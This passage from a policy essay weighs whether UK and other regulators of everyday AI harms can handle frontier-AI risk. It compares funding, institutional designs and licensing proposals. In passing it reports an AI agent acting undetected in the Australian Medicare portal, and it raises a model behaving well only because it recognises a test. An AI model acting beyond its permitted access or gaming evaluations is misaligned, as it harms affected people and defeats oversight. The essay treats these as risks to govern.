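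Smith objects to the clause and to the government introducing it so late that Parliament had little time to examine it. She also fears that companies will hold back models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The fear is reasonable, but the British delays happened before the country had any such law, so companies must have had other reasons for many of them.

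The business secretary rejected compulsory independent testing in early December, but that is compatible with the clause if ministers want a reserve power without a duty to test every frontier model. The Bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to return to the Bill on 7 December.

If the clause survives, it will be the best British example of a harm regulator's law extended to frontier risk. But it would still be a second-best tool, like the American export controls, and it wouldn't be capacity transfer in the strict sense because legislators created these rules to protect networks from attacks and breakdowns of every kind.

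The clause would also have the same limits as the cybersecurity focus in Washington and Brussels. It would do little about a chatbot that helps somebody grow a virus, because that person's computer and the chatbot would both be working normally. It might not cover a research model that no essential service uses.

Reporting deadlines also can't help with incidents nobody has noticed. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, told Muncaster that in the Australian Medicare breach it took months for anyone to detect and disclose what OpenAI's agent had done in the portal. The Bill's 24 hours would start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, so an operator that noticed nothing for three months could still meet the deadline. Baker wants companies to monitor what agents do while they run.

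Some parliamentarians want a much stronger power. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that peers called in September for emergency measures such as an AI "kill switch". Computer Weekly reported that the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with support from the campaign group Control AI, proposed an amendment to the same Bill that would let the government close data centres if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. The government's October plan did not include his proposal. Such a switch would work only on computers in Britain, and American companies run many of their models elsewhere.

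In the other direction, the institute had no legal powers to pass on, but its findings can still affect what legislators do for regulators. The written evidence on the Bill cited the institute's December 2025 report while arguing for better incident reporting, which would give the twelve regulators more information. Other people used the institute's work in this way, and Parliament would provide the legal power if it agrees.

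### Money and the regulators' ability to assess AI

The government has funded the institute and the regulators separately and, as far as the public record shows, has never moved money between them. In February 2024, ministers announced £10 million for the regulators. If only ten regulators had shared it equally, each would have received £1 million, enough to pay for a small team for a few years but not for a laboratory that runs experiments on large models.

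Before that year's election, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the regulators' funding "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge", Computer Weekly reported. The committee agreed that existing regulators should handle AI in their own sectors. Its chair, Greg Clark, worried that the regulators had far too little money compared with the companies they would have to hold to account. The committee wanted ministers to agree a larger sum with the regulators.

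In the same year, the institute directed £8.5 million in grants for AI safety research, including research on risks to society as a whole. This is the closest that frontier-risk funding has come to addressing everyday harms, and it was almost as much as all the regulators had received. But the grants went to researchers, so a regulator would benefit only if it read their work and knew how to apply it.

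Ministers have since promised to help improve the regulators' capabilities in response to the government's AI action plan, and by February 2026 they had announced an AI capability fund through the Regulatory Innovation Office. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he worried about offenders automating their work faster than the authorities could. He didn't say how large the fund was.

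The cyber regulators may get steadier funding than the rest. The Bill would let them recover the full cost of their work under the regime, according to ADS, and they would have to show how they spent the money. If the government gives them AI duties under the same rules, they might be able to charge for those too, as New York's office will charge the developers it oversees, but they would still need to find people who understand the models.

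It is also unclear how well the regulators cover AI's present harms, which are supposed to be where they gain experience. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found in 2023 that large parts of the economy had no regulator with clear responsibility for AI. Nobody comprehensively monitored recruitment, for example, so no dedicated regulator could have learned from the harms of software that sorts job applications, a standard example of present AI harm.

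Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government had completed the full review of such gaps that MPs requested in 2023. He said he had seen no review covering all of AI. Ministers had instead looked for gaps harm by harm and found one in online safety, where the law did not cover some chatbots. When she asked whether every regulator had checked its own powers, he could not answer for those outside his department and offered to write to her.

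## Whether separate origins count against capacity transfer

Most governments set up their frontier-risk bodies outside the harm regulators, and little has passed between the two since. A sceptic could turn this history into an argument against capacity transfer:

1. If regulating AI's everyday harms had built the capacity that frontier work needs, governments would have used it.
2. Governments mostly created new bodies instead.
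3. So regulating everyday harms had not built that capacity.

The conclusion may well be true, but the argument gives it only modest support. One reason is that a government can create a new body and then fill it with a regulator's staff and methods. This hardly matters for Britain, since nobody named in the taskforce's first report had come from a harm regulator. It matters more for the United States, where the new institute's first chief technology officer had led work on NIST's guide to managing mostly everyday AI risks.

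### Reasons to start afresh

British history gives the first premise some support. In 2019 the government proposed a new regulator for online harms but later gave the powers to Ofcom, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman describe in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Ministers were evidently willing to drop a plan for a new body when they thought an existing one could do the job.

But the sceptic's premise can't hold for every part of capacity. The FTC had the power to demand documents from companies, which the Biden administration's testers could have used, yet the administration put them in NIST. The sceptic's reasoning would wrongly imply that the FTC lacked this power.

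Governments also have reasons to start afresh that have little to do with what regulators know, such as speed. The AI taskforce copied how Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce had worked, according to Ritchie and colleagues. They also quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saying that the institute "moves as quickly as a tech startup". A regulator with a full caseload would have struggled to move that fast. A sceptic can reply that a unit in a hurry has more reason than most to borrow useful people. The taskforce took two people on secondment from a non-profit, and it could presumably have got a regulator's experts just as fast.

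Pay is also only a partial explanation. A new unit may be able to offer more than a regulator's salary scales allow, which helps explain why ministers didn't ask researchers at AI companies to join a regulator. But higher salaries would have attracted the regulators' own experts too, so pay doesn't explain why they stayed where they were.

Secrecy matters because some tests involve weapons. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the think tank's proposal for a new public AI laboratory, which would need strong information security to keep dangerous models from hostile actors and to contain the models themselves. The think tank also predicts that a "business-as-usual" public laboratory would fail, so it objected to ordinary public-sector working methods more than to gaps in regulators' knowledge. But a government can give security clearance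 to a regulator's statistician as easily as to an Oxford professor. If the statistician also knows nothing about nerve agents, the obstacle is a lack of expertise, and the sceptic is right about that part.

AI companies' trust in the British institute is harder to explain away. Companies lend it unreleased models partly because it can't punish them. The institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and Cavanaugh and Singer attribute this access to trust in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026). A company might refuse a regulator the same access, however good the regulator's engineers were. It might even object to the institute borrowing an engineer who would soon return to the regulator.

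Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that companies already trust the institute not to pass confidential information to regulators such as Ofcom. If so, similar confidentiality rules could have covered staff on loan. But that trust took time to earn, and in the summer of 2023 ministers had no record of protecting such information to reassure nervous companies.

Politicians who want publicity also have a reason to create new bodies. Sunak wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", and a prime minister can present a new institute at a summit much more easily than a bigger budget for the Health and Safety Executive. But launching an institute that couldn't test anything would have been embarrassing, so ministers had good reason to look for able people everywhere, including in the regulators.

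Of these reasons, only company trust does much to explain why the taskforce didn't even borrow staff from regulators. The others better explain the decision to create a new unit than the decision to bring in new people to staff it.

### Old institutions with new units

The bodies are less new than the second premise implies. NIST is more than a century old, the European Commission was enforcing digital rules before it opened the AI Office, and Singapore converted an existing research centre. A government that puts a team that tests frontier AI in an old agency may be using that agency's capacity, even under a new name.

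The sceptic can reply that a host's age is irrelevant because the transfer claim is about capacity built by working on present AI harms. Most of what the old hosts supplied came from other work, such as the Commission's long experience of investigating large companies. NIST's tests of bias in face recognition are the best exception. Of the thirteen bodies compared earlier, only the EU AI Office and New York's RAISE office belong to a harm regulator, and authorities in both places looked elsewhere for much of the expertise needed to test a model.

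A more careful premise, true as far as the public record shows, is that governments mostly looked outside the harm regulators for expertise in frontier models. But this supports a narrower conclusion, about expertise alone. It leaves open whether a harm regulator's procedures and legal powers are useful against catastrophic risks.

### What regulators could have learned by 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the British government announced its taskforce five months later. No regulator could have learned much about generative AI in that time.

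The regulators had some practice with older systems, but not much. Ritchie and colleagues report that in 2022 the Alan Turing Institute found a lack of AI expertise, too few resources and poor coordination among British agencies. That July, the government published a policy paper asking regulators to prefer guidance and voluntary measures, and to leave "hypothetical" risks alone. An agency that followed these instructions would have learned little about dangerous models, even with capable staff. The founding of the taskforce therefore can't show what regulators learned later, or what they might have learned under different instructions.

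The sceptic can point to more recent cases. By November 2025 regulators had had three years to deal with chatbots and faked images, but Australia put its new institute in the industry department. A year later New York's governor chose a university as the base for independent testing. These cases are better evidence on this point than the British one, but by then governments could copy a model that seemed to work, so they may not have looked closely at their regulators.

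The regulators' own limits are a more direct reason to accept the sceptic's conclusion than anything ministers did in 2023. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists the limits of regulatory action and a fragmented regulatory landscape among the problems with Britain's existing protections. If regulators are still struggling with present harms, they have probably not built much capacity to transfer.

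### A worked example

The more surprising the founding of a separate body would be if transfer were real, the more strongly it should count against transfer. "Transfer is real" here means the moderate claim that work on present AI harms gives a body useful capacity for frontier work. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

If the odds that capacity transfer is real start out even, it is real in 50 of 100 imagined cases. Suppose a government would create a separate body with probability 0.9 if transfer is not real, and with probability 0.6 even if it is, for reasons such as company trust. Governments would then create separate bodies in 45 of the cases without transfer and 30 of the cases with it. Transfer is real in 30 of these 75 cases, so learning only that a government created a separate body lowers belief in transfer from 50% to 40%.

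Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters to the size of the change. Here it is 0.6 to 0.9, or two to three, so odds of one to one become two to three. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Belief before | Chance of a separate body if transfer is real | Chance if it is not | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.9 | 49% |
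| 80% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 73% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 14% |

The second row applies to someone who thinks governments nearly always use good capacity when they have it. The third applies to someone who thinks governments start afresh almost regardless of the capacity they have, for whom the founding is hardly evidence. The last two rows show that people who disagreed strongly before considering the founding will still disagree strongly afterwards.

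Most objections to the sceptic's argument are reasons to put a higher number in the second column. If companies won't lend models to a regulator, a government will probably create a separate body even when its regulators have useful skills. It will probably also do so if its regulators haven't yet had the practice needed to gain those skills. Ofcom's history supports a lower number, because it shows that British ministers sometimes preferred an existing body. For Britain in 2023, a figure between 0.6 and 0.8 seems reasonable. With the 0.9 unchanged, the probability of transfer would be between 40% and 47%.

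Araujo and colleagues found that the British process heavily influenced the British, American and Japanese institutes, so their foundings are not three independent pieces of evidence. A government that copies Britain would probably do so whether or not its own regulators had anything to offer. The two probabilities for that government are then nearly equal, and its choice adds almost no evidence. Applying the two-to-three ratio to all three foundings would overstate the evidence by lowering belief from 50% to 23%.

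### The opposite inference from the EU

If separate origins count against transfer, the EU's choice of a harm regulator should count in favour of it. With the illustrative numbers, it should count heavily. If a government creates a separate body with probability 0.6 when transfer is real and 0.9 when it is not, it uses an existing regulator with probability 0.4 or 0.1. Seeing it use an existing regulator would raise belief in transfer from 50% to 80%, while seeing it create a separate body would lower belief to 40%. The rise is three times as large as the fall because using an existing regulator is the rarer choice.

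These numbers don't suit the EU, though. Its legislators were already negotiating an AI law when ChatGPT appeared, and the Commission was the obvious body to enforce rules for companies that sell across the whole market. The legislators would probably have given it the frontier duties even if everyday regulation had taught its officials nothing relevant. If the chance of their doing so was 0.8 with real transfer and 0.7 without it, belief in transfer rises only from 50% to 53%.

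The EU's origin also mostly concerns one part of capacity, the AI Office's legal powers. Even if a company hands over a model's weights when officials demand them, the officials still have to find out whether the model would help somebody make a virus, or whether it is behaving well only because it has recognised a test. The AI Act doesn't specify how to do this. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues thought the EU's staff, resources and access to top companies made it unlikely to work at the frontier of evaluations except in partnership with Britain and the United States. The office has hired since, but its evaluation unit was still small when the office's powers began.

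The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a similar problem in a proposed American framework. Companies would have to submit models to CAISI (now CAISSI) before release, but they could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. If the centre were understaffed, a company could therefore comply fully with the law and still release a model the centre had not finished testing.

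### Giving the technical institute legal powers

Governments have to decide who gets the powers and who employs the experts even if historians haven't settled the transfer claim. One option is to turn a technical institute into a regulator.

The campaign group ControlAI wants Britain to do this. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. Large data centres would need a second, and companies that build applications on a licensed model would need a third. Approval for an application would be automatic if it added no significant capability. A new board could order companies to shut down models. ControlAI's American proposal would take the institute out of the Commerce Department and make it an independent regulator.

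ControlAI argues that AI might cause human extinction, that companies' safety commitments are voluntary, and that governments have already agreed in principle that some risks are unacceptable. The best practical reason to give the institute the power to stop releases is that its staff already know how to test models. If they found a dangerous ability, they could stop the release without first convincing another agency. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits the British institute with publishing its testing tools, which would survive a change of government policy, but argues that tools give only partial protection if nobody has the authority to act on the results.

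This design makes little use of capacity from harm regulation and instead relies on researchers learning to regulate. That may be difficult too, since an expert in jailbreaking doesn't necessarily know how to write a licence that will hold up in court. The design also puts voluntary access at risk. Ritchie and colleagues thought that risk might be greater if the Trump administration treated foreign regulation of American models as overreach. ControlAI's proposal is particularly likely to provoke conflict because it would prohibit using AI systems to improve other AI systems, which the leading companies already do.

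### Extending the existing regulators

Extending existing regulators' remits to AI relies most on capacity transfer. The Tony Blair Institute makes a good case for using these regulators for most AI risks. Whether a system is safe depends partly on who uses it and for what, so a medical regulator will see dangers in a hospital chatbot that a laboratory test would miss. Regulators also already have legal powers, and the companies they supervise know them.

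The think tank's 2024 paper says that many existing regulators lack the money, powers and expertise to deal with present harms, and that some uses of AI, such as educational technology, have no regulator. It compares the £10 million the government had allocated to regulators with the £400 million allocated to the AI institute up to the end of the decade. A serious attempt at extension would have to change that ratio. The think tank also describes frontier models' risks to public safety as a gap that needs its own law, so its defence of the regulators doesn't depend on their ability to handle catastrophe.

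Ritchie gives the main practical argument against relying on extension. A state that wants models to resist jailbreaking can require this once of a few developers, or of thousands of businesses that use the models and can't change how developers train them. He compares this to cars, where the law covers both how people drive and whether manufacturers fit seatbelts. In the founding period, CNAS (2023), a submission on the website of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had similarly argued for dedicated rules for frontier models on top of sector regulation, because such models gain new abilities unpredictably and are hard to make reliably safe.

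The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to close gaps in AI regulation by creating a single independent regulator. *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* (Heaton, 2026) reports that people harmed by an unfair AI decision now have to go to several regulators, none of which is responsible for the whole problem. The new body would regulate the entire AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026), which presumably includes both biased hiring software and frontier models. If the same staff worked on both, it would test capacity transfer better than anything Britain has tried. But the regulator would have to be built while the most capable models kept improving, which would make it riskier if the skills didn't carry over.

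### Keeping the two apart with formal links

The remaining design separates the people who test models from the people who can punish companies. Ritchie and colleagues suggest keeping the AI Security Institute as a source of expertise, like the National Cyber Security Centre, and creating an independent regulator for frontier companies that would draw on the institute's advice. Writing later on his own, Ritchie compares the institute to a fire alarm and says that Britain now needs sprinklers and fire exits. He also warns that voluntary testing could fail when it matters most, because a company that learns of a new danger from the institute may find it harder to defend itself against a later negligence claim, and its lawyers might therefore prefer not to be told.

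The Tony Blair Institute wants the technical institute to have a legal basis but no power to regulate. People use "statutory" for both, but a law could protect the institute's independence and funding without letting it fine anyone. The think tank's model is the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data while the privacy regulator holds the enforcement powers. It cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning, because ministers meant to make that body independent but never did, which made it less effective. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* similarly calls for Congress to authorise the American institute permanently and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts. That seems like good advice whether or not the transfer claim is right, because the American centre has lost its director so often.

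This design seems the best supported of the three, because it works even if little capacity transfers. The institute keeps the companies' trust, the regulator has powers, and neither has to take on the other's role. Formal links between them help the regulator use any skills that do carry over. The Tony Blair Institute suggests that the technical institute's testing tools and access to systems could serve several regulators, and that the technical institute should have a mandate to share relevant information with them.

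The advocates also disagree about the links between the institute and the regulator. Ritchie wants strict limits on what the institute can tell the regulator, so that companies don't fear that voluntary tests will be used as evidence against them. He notes that financial services solved a similar problem decades ago. But with stricter limits, the regulator learns less about any particular model and has more need for its own testers. Britain would then have to recruit two teams of testers from a very small pool.

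A government could delay creating a regulator by giving ministers interim powers to act on the safety institute's advice in an emergency. The Tony Blair Institute's paper says its contributors considered this option, having agreed that a frontier regulator might eventually be necessary but not on when to create it. However, a company would then have to expect any test result that worried the safety institute to reach a minister who could act on it, so the institute might lose some of the trust that the separation was meant to protect.
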